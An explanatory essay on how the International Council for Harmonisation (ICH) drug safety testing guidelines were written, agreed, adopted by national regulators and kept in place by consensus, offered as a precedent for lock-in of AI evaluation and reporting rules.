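# Harmonized drug safety testing under the International Council for Harmonisation as a precedent for lock-in of AI evaluation and reporting rules

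## Drug safety testing before 1990 and what lock-in means

In the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), drug regulators and industry associations write common technical guidelines on how companies test new medicines, manufacture them and report the results. Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded ICH in 1990 as the International Conference on Harmonisation. It took its present name in 2015, when it became a non-profit association under Swiss law. ICH guidelines have no legal force by themselves, but many countries have adopted them and companies seldom depart from them. ICH offers more than thirty years of evidence on what happens when several governments settle on one way of testing products that can do serious harm.

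### How a medicine reaches the market

Before giving a new compound to people, the company developing it, called the sponsor, runs nonclinical studies, which test safety in animals, cells or computer models. Clinical trials in people follow, normally in three phases. Phase 1 trials usually enrol a few healthy volunteers and test the drug's safety and how the body handles it. Phase 2 trials test a range of doses in patients, and Phase 3 trials test whether the medicine works in larger groups. The sponsor then sends all the evidence to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the medicine may go on sale.

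Sponsors use nonclinical studies to help choose the first human dose and identify which organs trial doctors should monitor. The studies also cover harms that would be unethical or impractical to study in a trial, such as cancers that take years to develop or damage to an unborn child.

General toxicity comes first. Laboratory staff give groups of animals the drug every day at several dose levels, keep an untreated group for comparison, and afterwards examine the animals' blood and organs. Sponsors normally use one rodent, most often the rat, and one non-rodent, most often the dog. They want to find the highest dose that does no observable harm, and to compare the amount of drug in the animals' blood at that dose with the amount in patients' blood:

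safety margin = exposure in animals at the highest harmless dose ÷ exposure in patients at the treatment dose

The usual minimum safety margin is ten, according to a rule of thumb in a chapter of *Global Approach in Safety Testing* (van der Laan and DeGeorge, eds., 2013). A smaller margin may be acceptable for a drug against a life-threatening disease. Regulators and company scientists wrote the handbook, and many of them negotiated the ICH safety guidelines.

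The other studies are more specialised. Genotoxicity tests, the first of them in bacteria, show whether a drug damages genes or chromosomes. In the standard cancer study, rats receive the drug for about two years and pathologists then examine them for tumours. Reproduction studies cover fertility, the embryo and the growth of the young after birth. Safety pharmacology deals with the heart, breathing and the nervous system, where a single dose can kill. Brown (2020), in *FDA, ICH, and the 3Rs*, a set of FDA slides on reducing animal use, gives an illustrative order for a medicine that patients will take for a long time:

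| Step | Nonclinical studies that support it |
|---|---|
| Phase 1, up to 2 weeks of dosing | Genotoxicity tests in bacteria and mammalian cells; safety pharmacology; 2-week studies in rats and dogs |
| Phase 2, up to 4 weeks of dosing | Genotoxicity test in live animals; 4-week studies in rats and dogs |
| Phase 3, 6 months of dosing | 6-month rat study; 9-month dog study; embryo studies in rats and rabbits |
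| Sale | 2-year rat cancer study; 6-month cancer study in genetically modified mice; rat study of development before and after birth |

The longest studies come last, so a sponsor that abandons a drug after Phase 1 never has to run them.

Sponsors pay for the safety testing, which they do in their own laboratories or buy from contract laboratories, and the regulator reviews the reports. Countries differ in how early the regulator steps in. When van der Laan and DeGeorge were writing, the FDA could ask for more animal studies before a trial began, while in Japan a sponsor only had to register the trial. European countries each had their own arrangements, and in some of them medical ethics committees were mainly responsible for the early review.

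### Different studies for the same drug

Much of the divergence of the 1980s goes back to thalidomide. This sleeping drug went on sale in Germany in October 1957, when German law did not require reproduction studies, and was soon commonly recommended for morning sickness. Thousands of women who took it gave birth to children with malformed limbs before the manufacturer withdrew it in 1961. Governments then each hurried to write their own new testing requirements. In van der Laan and DeGeorge's handbook, Rolf Bass, who later led ICH's work on reproduction studies, and two co-authors call the result a "somewhat nonsensical piling up of test packages".

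The US, Europe and Japan all divided reproduction testing into three segments, covering fertility, the weeks in which the embryo's organs form, and the time around birth, but their instructions for each segment differed. For the fertility study, US rules had sponsors dose female rats through pregnancy and nursing, European rules through pregnancy only, and Japanese rules no later than day 7 of pregnancy. For the embryo study, only Japan asked sponsors to let some of the young be born and then examine them. One authority might expect dosing from day 5 to day 16 of pregnancy and another from day 6 to day 18, and Japan applied its window so strictly that sponsors sometimes had to repeat the study. A sponsor with a complete set of US studies still needed Japanese versions of the first two segments. A sponsor with a complete Japanese set needed the European and US fertility studies and the European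 versions of the other two segments.

Few people thought these differences protected anyone. Japan's health ministry reviewed them and announced in 1989 that the differences in dosing period and top dose were of minor importance, and that it could accept data from studies that followed foreign recommendations. In practice, it still struggled with foreign studies that lacked other measurements on the Japanese list.

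Regulators disagreed more seriously about how long general toxicity studies should last. In the mid-1980s a sponsor might have to dose animals for 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on where it applied. The FDA wanted at least 12 months in non-rodents, while European regulators accepted 6. Sources conflict on Japan. *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, a comparison of national drug standards, reports that Japan required 12 months before ICH, while the handbook reports that Japan accepted 6 by the time the talks opened. Companies selling worldwide ran partly duplicate studies of 6 and 12 months, according to ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998), the guideline that eventually addressed the problem.

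The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported in April 1992 that the FDA expected harmonization to shorten long-term testing by six months or more. Two industry scientists estimated in 1997 that a common length for non-rodent studies would reduce the number of studies needed from three to two and the number of animals used by about a third. Both figures are forecasts by people who favoured the change, so they indicate only the rough scale of the savings. The financial savings are even harder to estimate. The handbook's figure of $2 million or more is for a new comparison of study lengths using six disputed drugs, which nobody carried out.

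Under these arrangements, the strictest authority determined how much testing a global company did. If Europe dropped an unnecessary study that the FDA still wanted, a company selling in both places ran it anyway. Dropping a requirement therefore did little to reduce testing for global companies until the other regulators dropped it too.

### Brussels, April 1990

By 1988 the differences had become a trade issue. A delegation from the European Commission and the European drug industry visited Japan that year and came to see them as an obstacle to closer cooperation. The companies argued that narrowing them would make new medicines cheaper to develop. Fernand Sauer, who ran the Commission's small pharmaceuticals team, had already accompanied several trade delegations to the United States and Japan, with "few tangible results" by his own account. He began bringing the chairs of Europe's scientific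 working parties so that specialists could talk to their counterparts. Europe could also offer a model, since its member states had spent the 1980s aligning their own drug rules for a single market. Sauer had pressed for a three-way effort at a World Health Organization conference of drug regulators in Tokyo in 1986. His US and Japanese colleagues agreed to it on the margins of the next conference, in Paris in 1989.

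The founding meeting took place in Brussels in April 1990. Sauer remembers chairing the first session of the steering committee there. EMA, the European Medicines Agency, dates only the committee's creation to Brussels and puts its first meeting in Tokyo that October. There were six founding parties, a regulator and an industry association from each region:

- the European Commission and the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations
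- the FDA and the US manufacturers' association now called PhRMA
- Japan's Ministry of Health and Welfare and the Japan Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association

The World Health Organization, Canada and the European Free Trade Association sent observers, and the international federation of drug manufacturers provided the secretariat.

The founders wanted to discuss the differences in testing requirements scientifically, accept one another's research results where safety allowed, and make practical proposals for bringing the requirements closer together. They also wanted to end what Sauer calls the unethical repetition of tests in animals and humans. The regulators signed no treaty, but each promised to put the results through its own domestic procedures, and any of them could block a guideline. More than 1,000 people attended the first public conference, in Brussels in November 1991. Expert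 groups had by then started work on eleven topics.

ICH sorts its guidelines into four families. Quality (Q) covers manufacture, purity and shelf life. Safety (S) covers nonclinical safety, including the animal and cell studies described above. Efficacy (E) covers trials in people, including the side effects that patients report. Multidisciplinary (M) covers topics that fit none of the other three, such as the timing of animal studies relative to human trials, or the shared format for applications. Brown counted over 100 guidelines and related documents as of August 2020.

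### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a standard persists because switching is costly or needs many parties to move together, even if they know of a better alternative. The economic historian Paul David set out the idea in 1985 using the example of the typewriter. The QWERTY keyboard spread in the late nineteenth century, and David thought it persisted because typists' skills had to match employers' machines, each new QWERTY typist gave employers another reason to buy QWERTY machines, and retraining was expensive. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

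Four years later the economist Brian Arthur expressed the argument mathematically. Suppose that two technologies compete and that buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer the first technology by an amount *d*, and half prefer the second by the same amount. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds an amount *r* to its value for the next buyer. A buyer who naturally prefers the first will choose the second once the second leads by more than *d*/*r* buyers. If *d* is 10 and *r* is 1, a lead of 11 is enough. From then on both kinds of buyer choose the second, and its lead can only grow. Arthur proved that one of the two technologies is certain to gain such a lead eventually. The chance order of early arrivals decides which one does, and the other may have been better for everybody.

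Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the typewriter story in 1990. They argued that the Navy experiments were badly controlled and that Dvorak was probably involved in them. They also pointed to a 1956 US government test in which retraining typists on his keyboard was not worthwhile. If they are right, QWERTY lasted because nobody had shown that it was worse. Similarly, the fact that regulators have kept a safety test for decades does not show whether it is locked in or just has no proven better alternative.

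Wide adoption is therefore no proof of lock-in. If every regulator accepts a test and any one of them could drop it tomorrow at little cost, the test is merely popular. Nor is it lock-in when people keep a standard because the evidence supports it. In 1991 the ICH parties agreed on six months for general toxicity studies in rodents, and six months was still the recommendation in 2020. The experts had a reason: in their experience, a one-year rodent study turned up nothing important that the six-month study and the two-year cancer study missed between them. (The reasoning does lean on the two-year study, so anyone who drops that study reopens the question of the shorter one. David would have recognised the problem.)

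Three questions separate lock-in from its lookalikes, and the later sections put them to each case:

1. Did the parties know of a better alternative at the time? Hindsight does not count. There should be a published comparison, or a regulator already accepting the alternative.
2. Was it costly to switch alone? For a sponsor the cost might be a refusal or a long delay in one market. For a regulator it might be that companies go on running the old study for everyone else.
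3. Did the delay come from the need to move together, and not from missing evidence? What the parties did in the meantime is the best clue: whether they were gathering data, or had the data and were waiting for one another.

Lock-in explains a delay only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The dispute over dog studies looks like lock-in but fails this test, because most of the delay came from a real disagreement about evidence. The second answer is plainly yes, since the dispute kept duplicate studies going from 1991 to 1998, but the first is doubtful. An industry survey of more than 100 cases found only two in which the second six months had revealed anything noteworthy. The FDA had about 30 cases of its own, and in some of them the late findings were serious enough to go on the drug's label or interrupt trials. Regulators from all three regions reviewed 16 disputed drugs and concluded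 that a nine-month study would or could have caught the late findings, but they could not agree on whether those findings mattered for patients. Nine months became the common recommendation, though the FDA noted in 1999 that longer studies might suit some drugs better.

The third question does not always have a clear answer, though. The $2 million experiment might have settled the dog dispute early, but it never took place because the companies could not agree that it was worth doing. Evidence can be missing because nobody will pay for it alone, and the scientific uncertainty then results partly from a failure to act together.

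These questions now arise for artificial intelligence because jurisdictions are starting to converge on rules for evaluating and reporting on the most capable models. The European Union and California, for example, both require the largest developers to document how they assess severe risks. Common rules could spare developers the kind of duplicate work that drug companies faced in the 1980s, but governments are writing them while testing methods are still changing quickly.

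## How an ICH guideline is written and agreed

An ICH guideline usually takes several years to write. Experts from regulators and industry associations draft it in a working group set up for the topic. At any one time, 30 or more groups are active, with over 700 experts, according to FDA's staff manual *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024). Two bodies oversee the groups. The Assembly, which includes all members, adopts the guidelines. A smaller Management Committee handles administration and money, supervises the working groups and screens proposals for new ones.

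### From proposal to concept paper

ICH chooses new topics once a year. In the autumn, the Management Committee sets the criteria and the secretariat in Geneva calls for proposals, which are due in early December. A subcommittee hears presentations in January. Every party on the Management Committee, including industry associations, then ranks the proposals. The committee adds up the rankings in March and sends its recommendations to the Assembly, which decides in the spring.

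VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH Website* (2017) describes rules under which ICH's governing committee had to approve every project, including maintenance of an existing guideline, and each project began with a concept paper. An ageing guideline is therefore revised only if somebody proposes it and enough others think the work is worth their experts' time.

The concept paper describes the problem, lists the questions to settle and gives a timetable. An informal working group writes it after the Assembly approves an outline, and everyone in the group must agree on the text before it goes to the Management Committee. Some projects also need a business plan. The same people then usually form the expert working group that writes the guideline. Because the concept paper fixes the scope, a party that dislikes part of a project can try to remove it before work on the guideline starts.

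Each expert group has two leaders, a rapporteur and a regulatory chair. The rapporteur directs the scientific work and tries to reconcile the members' views. The rapporteur normally comes from the party that proposed the topic, which may be an industry association. The regulatory chair, who always comes from a regulator, keeps the group to its timetable and refers disputes to the Management Committee when the two leaders cannot resolve them. If the rapporteur comes from industry, the chair also convenes discussions for regulators only.

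The three founding regulators (the FDA, the European Commission and Japan's health ministry) must send experts to every group. Each may send two, not counting a rapporteur or chair. Other parties can generally send one expert but do not have to.

### The five steps

| Step | What happens | Who approves | Industry's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The expert group drafts a technical document | The lead expert of each party | Helps draft and signs |
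| 2a | The Assembly confirms that there is enough agreement to continue | The Assembly | Takes part in the discussion |
| 2b | The document becomes a draft guideline | Regulators only | None |
| 3 | Regulators collect public comments and the expert group revises the draft | The lead experts | Comments and helps revise |
| 4 | The draft becomes a final guideline | Regulators only | No vote |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect | Each regulator, under its own law | No formal role |

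At Step 1 a lead expert signs for a whole organisation, so the FDA's expert must first get the text approved by an internal group of specialists and the agency's senior scientists for the subject. Named senior officials then have two weeks to raise major concerns. An industry expert who refuses to sign at this step can hold up the document just as a regulator's expert can, unless the leaders or the Management Committee resolve the disagreement.

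Domestic law can also limit what a group proposes. In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval before they ask the public for new kinds of information. The FDA expects the resulting delay to be "incompatible with harmonization efforts", so it tells its experts to raise any such request early so they can look for another approach.

Step 2 is split in two because industry members take part when the Assembly considers the technical document, but only regulators can turn it into a draft guideline.

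Companies that have no expert in the group get their main chance to influence the text at Step 3, according to *ICH Quality Guidelines* from ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. Each regulator publishes the draft and invites comments from its own region, while people elsewhere can write to the secretariat. The experts who read those comments have already negotiated and signed a compromise, so an objection has to be strong enough to make them renegotiate it. The FDA says each party's lead expert then signs the revised text.

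Comments sometimes lead to changes. In April 2025, ICH issued a draft of Q1, a guideline on stability testing, which shows how long a medicine keeps in storage. The final version contained several modifications, according to *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The Assembly adopted it at its meeting in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026, about nineteen months after the draft, and ICH published it on 26 November, according to GMP-Verlag's *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline*. Q1 replaces a series of older stability guidelines.

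At Step 5, each regulator implements the guideline through its own national procedures, but by then it can change very little. When the FDA writes guidance by itself, offices across the agency can demand policy changes during the final review. With an ICH guideline, they can correct only spelling, punctuation and layout. Any larger change needs new approval from every ICH party, so FDA staff have to raise problems earlier.

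### Clarifying, revising and maintaining a guideline

ICH calls the five steps the formal procedure and uses them for every new topic. RAPS lists three other procedures, for questions and answers, revisions, and maintenance.

A question-and-answer document helps users interpret a guideline they have found unclear. It can settle how a recommendation applies to an unusual case, but it does not change the recommendation. If the answers add little of substance, ICH can finalise them without public consultation.

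A revision can change any part of a guideline or add to it, and must go through the same five steps and get the same agreement as a new guideline. ICH marks a revised guideline with an R and a number, so E6(R3) is the third revision of the guideline on how to conduct clinical trials.

ICH uses the much narrower maintenance procedure for a few documents that need regular technical updates, such as the guideline that limits how much solvent may remain in a medicine after manufacture. When new toxicity data appear, experts can add a solvent or correct a limit without reopening the rest of the text.

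Removing an animal study from the standard set or replacing it with another method takes a revision, because the quicker routes are of little use for this.

### The 2015 reform

ICH was not a legal entity for its first 25 years. A Steering Committee of the six founding parties ran it by consensus, with industry holding half the seats. Regulators had already gained some power before 2015. A change described in RAPS's *ICH to Minimize Role of Industry in Harmonization* allowed only regulators to chair expert groups. The three founding regulators could also start work on a topic without industry's support if all three agreed.

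The larger reform came on 23 October 2015, when ICH became an association under Swiss law. *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), written by the chair of the new Assembly, explains why. ICH wanted to separate the regulators' power to decide from the role of the companies they regulate, publish more about its work and bring in other countries. An informal arrangement would have been hard to run with many more participants. ICH also wanted to depend less on industry money, and planned to charge every member a fee.

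The Assembly tries to decide by consensus and votes only in exceptional cases when it cannot reach one. Each member then has one vote, but industry members cannot vote on adopting guidelines. Regulators that join are expected to implement the guidelines, and industry members agree to support compliance with them.

The founders kept a special position, most visibly on the Management Committee. All six have permanent seats there, as do Canada and Switzerland. Three of the founders are industry associations. The Assembly can elect up to six more members, at most four regulators and two industry associations, so a full committee of 14 has nine regulators and five industry associations. Because the committee ranks proposals and approves concept papers, permanent seats give the founders lasting influence over which guidelines ICH writes or reopens.

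Regulators that want to join must also implement some existing guidelines before they can help change them. Under the 2016 rules, an applicant had to have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years and sent experts to working groups. It also had to have implemented at least the guidelines on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials. Observers can attend the Assembly but cannot vote, and most have no automatic right to send experts.

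Membership has grown quickly all the same. ICH had ten members in October 2016, and 18 members and 33 observers by the time of its anniversary history, ICH (2021). In June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, after Pakistan and New Zealand joined as observers at the Assembly in Rio de Janeiro, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). (Swissmedic is the Swiss regulator.)

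At the same meeting, the Assembly approved a Strategic Vision describing ICH's mission and its role in public health. ICH is also preparing a multi-year roadmap for its guidelines, which will include a new process for choosing topics. At present, ICH compares only the proposals it receives each winter. A multi-year plan could set aside time for old guidelines that nobody has proposed to revise, though Swissmedic gives no details of how the new process will work.

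### Why an agreed text tends to stay

Consensus makes it hard to adopt a guideline and at least as hard to replace one. If the members cannot agree on a revision, the existing text remains in force without anyone having to defend it or vote to renew it.

A simple calculation gives a feel for the effect. Suppose that *n* parties must all agree to a change, and that each would accept it with probability *p*, independently of the others:

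probability that the change passes = *p*ⁿ

If *p* is 90 per cent, a change has about a 53 per cent chance with six parties and about a 7 per cent chance with 25. Real members agree more often than this because they bargain with one another and smaller regulators may follow larger ones. Still, each additional party whose agreement is required can block a change, and the existing text stays in place by default.

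The same rule makes the first agreed text hard to change. In 1990, if the parties had failed to agree, every regulator would have kept its own requirements. Once they had signed a common guideline, failing to agree on a change left that guideline in place, including any weak compromise in it. A regulator that had reluctantly given way in the first negotiation could not get its old position back through ICH without persuading the others.

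The Assembly can in principle settle a disagreement by vote, but outvoting a large regulator might not change what companies do. If the Assembly dropped an animal study and that regulator kept asking for it, companies selling worldwide would go on running it, much as they did before 1990. Members therefore have good reason to wait for a reluctant regulator, even when they have the votes to proceed.

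Reluctance may be justified. A regulator that has seen a study catch serious harms should be able to stop others from abolishing it, and the FDA's resistance over the length of dog studies was at least partly based on such experience. But the consensus rule protects obsolete requirements just as well as useful safeguards, so a text's survival is weak evidence of its merit.

Members can also agree on a guideline without resolving the underlying conflict. Critics had said that Q12, a guideline on manufacturing changes after a medicine goes on sale, did not fit European Union law. Members still adopted it, as Pink Sheet reported in *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes*. Such a compromise gets a text through the Assembly but leaves the regulators who implement it to deal with the conflict.

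### The dispute over industry's influence

If first texts tend to last, it matters who wrote them. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed studied the toxicology guidelines of the 1990s and argued, in articles published in 2001 and 2002, that ICH had lowered safety standards to suit drug companies. They said regulators and large companies justified looser testing by promising faster access to innovative medicines. They thought it highly implausible that patients benefited from this trade-off.

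The structure of ICH at the time gave some grounds for suspicion. Industry held half the founding seats and provided the secretariat, while patients had no seat. Companies also had a financial interest in shorter studies.

Whether a guideline lowered standards depends partly on the starting point. The nine months agreed for dog studies was shorter than the FDA's old requirement but longer than Europe's. Global companies had been following the strictest rule, so for them it meant less testing, and on that point Abraham and Reed were right.

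Less testing does not necessarily make medicines less safe. ICH's defenders reply that the guidelines removed duplicate studies and studies that gave regulators little information. This is convincing for the duplicated reproduction studies of the 1980s and for the LD50 test, which measured the dose that killed half the animals and which the ICH parties agreed in 1991 to abandon for medicines. It is less convincing for the dog studies, because the months of testing that the FDA gave up had sometimes produced findings.

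The World Health Organization raised a different problem in a 2002 report on countries outside ICH. Rich countries and research-based companies had written the guidelines with new medicines in mind, but regulators elsewhere were beginning to treat them as a world standard. Local manufacturers of older, cheaper medicines might not be able to afford the quality requirements. If they stopped production, the loss of essential drugs could do more harm than the lower standard. This criticism, that ICH's rules were too demanding, is the opposite of the earlier one, but both include the complaint that people with a great deal at stake had no part in writing the rules.

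ICH has since addressed some of this criticism. Associations of generic and non-prescription manufacturers had become members by 2016, and many more regulators have joined. ICH also points out that regulators now have the final say on guidelines. This is true of formal adoption, but industry still has considerable influence over the drafting. By its own account, the European industry federation, EFPIA, can appoint experts to every working group and has more than 60 of them at work. In September 2024, two of its people were serving as rapporteurs.

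Much of this involvement is hard to avoid. Companies run the studies and hold most of the unpublished data, so regulators writing alone would know less about which tests detect problems. The reform lets regulators refuse a text that industry experts have helped to write. But it did not reopen the guidelines of the 1990s, and regulators who now think one of them is too lenient or too demanding still have to win agreement to change it.

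## How the guidelines became requirements in many countries

Each regulator implements ICH guidelines under its own law, so the same guideline can be voluntary in one country and mandatory in another. The difference is smaller in practice, because regulators usually expect a company that departs from a voluntary guideline to explain why.

### One text, several legal forms

The FDA issues ICH guidelines as guidance for industry. An ICH guideline on clinical trials, for example, is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" (FDA, 2025). A sponsor may take a different approach if it satisfies the law. FDA staff have less freedom, because the agency's regulation on guidance documents lets them depart from one only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. A reviewer therefore needs permission to accept a substitute for the recommended study, but not to insist on that study.

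In the European Union, the EMA committee that assesses medicines for people implements each finished ICH text as a European guideline, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. These guidelines are not law, but under the EU's main directive on medicines, applicants must take them into account when preparing an application.

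Japan's health ministry issues a notification, which tells companies and local authorities what it expects. When ICH finished M7, a guideline on impurities that can damage DNA, in July 2014, Pharma Japan reported that a notification would follow. Notifications are administrative guidance, not legislation, but Japan has had a binding ministerial ordinance on the conduct of clinical trials since 1997.

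Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, counts an ICH guideline among the documents that "reflect the current state of science and technology" once ICH members have endorsed it by consensus (*Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2024). A company that prefers another method then has to show that its method is scientifically sound as well as legally permitted.

Egypt has gone furthest in making the guidelines binding. In May 2026 the Egyptian Drug Authority adopted the whole quality series, Q1 to Q14, as "binding technical references" (*Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines*, 2026). Companies must apply them in proportion to the product's complexity and the risk to patients. The notice lists the old stability guidelines, Q1A to Q1F, which ICH replaced six months later. The authority says it keeps in line with later revisions, but a regulator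 has more to update when a text it has made binding changes.

### Australia's adoptions in 2026

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), is an observer at ICH. Observers have no duties, as Lindström-Gommers noted in 2016, so ICH does not oblige Australia to adopt anything. Even so, the TGA has about 370 international guidelines in force, according to its *Adoption of International Scientific Guidelines in Australia R01-2026* (2026). They come from ICH, the EU and the FDA.

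Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, publishes a list of candidate guidelines, asks the public whether to adopt them and checks that they fit Australian requirements. In 2026 it completed two such rounds and adopted every guideline in both. According to the TGA, the first covered 23 guidelines, including ICH texts on managing quality risks and validating laboratory methods, and a notice about changes to cancer testing in rodents. The second, completed in November, covered 11, including E19, which allows sponsors to collect less safety data in some late trials, and M11, a template for trial protocols. Only seven people or organisations commented on the second list.

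The TGA added notes that fit the guidelines into Australian law without changing their technical recommendations. E19 and M11 are not conditions of Australia's schemes for authorising clinical trials, and none of the 11 guidelines applies to listed medicines or registered complementary medicines. Where a guideline cites European or American legislation, the cited requirements do not apply in Australia. The TGA also gave sponsors time to adjust to the new version of E6, the clinical-trials guideline. They may follow either version between January 2026 and January 2027, according to the law firm Opportuna Legal.

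Australian legislation generally does not require sponsors to follow the guidelines, but a sponsor must justify any deviation that is relevant to its application. A sponsor that follows them does not have to show that the recommended studies are worth running, so the burden of argument falls on whoever wants to do something new.

### The membership ladder

Regulators that want a vote in ICH take on more than Australia has. ICH sorts its guidelines into three tiers:

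| Tier | Guidelines | What ICH expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 (stability), Q7 (manufacture of active ingredients), E6 (conduct of clinical trials) | Implementation before joining |
| 2 | E2A, E2B(R3) and E2D (reporting of side effects), M1 (a dictionary of medical terms), M4 (the Common Technical Document) | Implementation as the next priority |
| 3 | The remaining guidelines, including those on nonclinical safety | Implementation in time |

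Applicants now also need a plan for implementing all the other guidelines, according to SB E-news's report on Nigeria's admission (2025). Nigeria and South Africa both joined in November 2025. Pink Sheet's *ICH Wraps Up Organizational Changes To Deliver On Global Initiative Promise* (2018) reported that ICH's long-term aim is for every regulator in the association to implement every guideline.

No Tier 1 or Tier 2 guideline covers nonclinical safety testing. M4, in Tier 2, specifies where in an application a sponsor should put its animal studies, but not which studies to do. A regulator could therefore meet the entry requirement and implement every Tier 2 guideline without implementing any guideline on animal testing.

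Singapore and the United Kingdom had the safety guidelines before they became ICH members, which weakens the claim that membership spreads the guidelines. Singapore's regulator, HSA, lists November 2011 as its date for S8 (harm to the immune system) and S9 (cancer drugs), and November 2013 for S10 (drugs that react to light), in its *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*. Singapore was still an observer in October 2016. The United Kingdom had applied ICH guidelines for decades as part of the EU before its regulator became a member in its own right. MHRA's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* dates that membership to May 2022.

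Membership may still matter for regulators that start with little in place. The best evidence is that Brazil, China and Türkiye, all newer members, accounted for most of the recent rise in the use of Tier 3 guidelines. But those guidelines cover many subjects besides safety testing, and nobody has compared these countries with similar ones that did not join.

### China joins in 2017

China's drug regulator joined the ICH in June 2017. In January 2018 it announced dates for applying the five Tier 2 guidelines. Applications for new kinds of medicine had to use the Common Technical Document from February 2018. From May, sponsors had to follow ICH rules when they reported serious and unexpected side effects during trials, but companies had longer to change how they reported side effects of medicines already on sale. In June 2018 the ICH Assembly elected China to the Management Committee.

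China changed other rules at about the same time. From July 2018, a sponsor could begin a clinical trial if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days. No ICH guideline requires this rule, which China wrote into its Drug Administration Law in 2019. To clear a large backlog of applications, the central government had begun to overhaul drug review in August 2015, almost two years before China joined ICH. Joining was partly a result of that reform, so ICH membership probably did not cause all the changes that followed.

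That complicates the most striking figure about China, a 622-day fall in the median time between a new medicine's first approval anywhere in the world and the company's application there. The figure comes from *Harmonizing health* (2025), an article by staff of the drug company Sanofi and the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), which uses data from 14 multinational companies to compare 2022 with the period before China's involvement with ICH. Harmonization probably helped, since a company could reuse more of the application it had written for Europe or the United States. But a faster regulator in a fast-growing market would have attracted earlier applications anyway, and the data offer no way to separate the two effects.

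### What three surveys measured

ICH has commissioned three surveys from CIRS on how far regulators use its guidelines. In each, CIRS asked regulators what they had done and asked companies whether they agreed.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators covered | 15 | 10 | 19 |
| Companies | 32 | 30 | 26 |
| Tier 2 guidelines implemented | 47% | 64% | 73% |
| Tier 3 guidelines implemented | Not studied | 70% | 79% |

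The percentages exclude Canada, Switzerland and the three founding regulators. In the surveys, implementation means putting a guideline into effect nationally, while adherence means applying it properly in daily work.

*ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry* (Brennan, 2019) reports that nearly all the regulators surveyed had implemented the three Tier 1 guidelines, which are required for entry, in 2019. The regulators said they had mostly adopted ICH texts without modification. Observers had modified the most texts, newer members fewer, and long-standing members the fewest. Two of the Tier 1 guidelines, Q1 and Q7, were among those modified more than others. Every authority considered its own changes justified, on the grounds that they clarified the text without adding requirements.

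*ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) describes a 2021 survey covering 55 guidelines, six newer members and four observers. Most guidelines were in use. Those implemented more slowly included S5(R3), the revised guideline on reproduction studies, and Q12, on manufacturing changes. For the Tier 2 guidelines that lagged, respondents cited additional requirements in the text, too few staff, conflicts with local rules and poor understanding of the guidelines.

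The 2024 survey was larger, covering 64 guidelines, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. All 19 regulators that CIRS approached replied, as did 70 per cent of the companies. GMP Publishing's *ICH* reports that nine of the ten newer members had implemented and adhered to at least 80 per cent of the Tier 2 guidelines, and the tenth to 40 per cent. (A plain average of those ten would be at least 76 per cent, so the official 73 per cent must come from a different group or a different way of counting.) It also gives a range of 5 to 95 per cent for Tier 3.

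The trend over time is less certain than it looks because the group of regulators kept changing. Four of the ten regulators in 2021 were observers, while *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) lists ten full members for 2024 and counts the observers separately. That difference may explain some of the rise, but some of it is clearly real. The increase in Tier 2, for instance, came mainly from E2B(R3), an electronic format for side-effect reports, and M1, both of which had lagged in 2021.

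The low use of S1B(R1) bears directly on lock-in. This guideline, agreed in 2022, allows a sponsor to argue from existing data that a two-year rat study would add nothing. In 2024 it was among the least used guidelines in the newer member countries, and also at the three founding regulators and those of Canada and Switzerland. Those five regulators had implemented 86 to 100 per cent of a selected group of Tier 3 guidelines, but adhered to only 28 to 86 per cent of them.

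The low adherence may simply reflect a lack of cases. A regulator cannot show that it applies a new guideline properly until sponsors have used it, and cancer studies come late in a drug's development. This explains Q12 less convincingly, because ICH endorsed it in November 2019 and it still had low adherence almost five years later. ISPE also described its introduction as slow worldwide.

A company that sells worldwide therefore waits twice, first for ICH members to agree on a guideline and then for every regulator that matters to the company to put it into effect. Staff shortages and conflicts with local rules can often explain the second wait, but missing evidence cannot, because the members have already settled the science by then.

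### How far to believe the answers

Regulators had a reason to report good results. According to Swissmedic, ICH used the 2024 results to help decide which members could be elected to the Management Committee, and observers could cite them when applying to join. Nigeria and South Africa took part as observers and were members just over a year later.

The companies' answers provide a useful check on the regulators' answers, and the two mostly matched. In 2019 they differed on a few guidelines, including the electronic version of the Common Technical Document. But companies can judge only the regulators they have dealt with, which may be very few for a new guideline. DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights* describes a separate company survey on E17, a guideline on trials that run in several regions at once. Most companies had discussed their plans with Japan's regulator since it implemented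 the guideline. Only about a third had done so in most of the other countries of interest, and only one had in Saudi Arabia. If companies have as little experience with other new guidelines, their agreement with a regulator's account adds little evidence that it is accurate.

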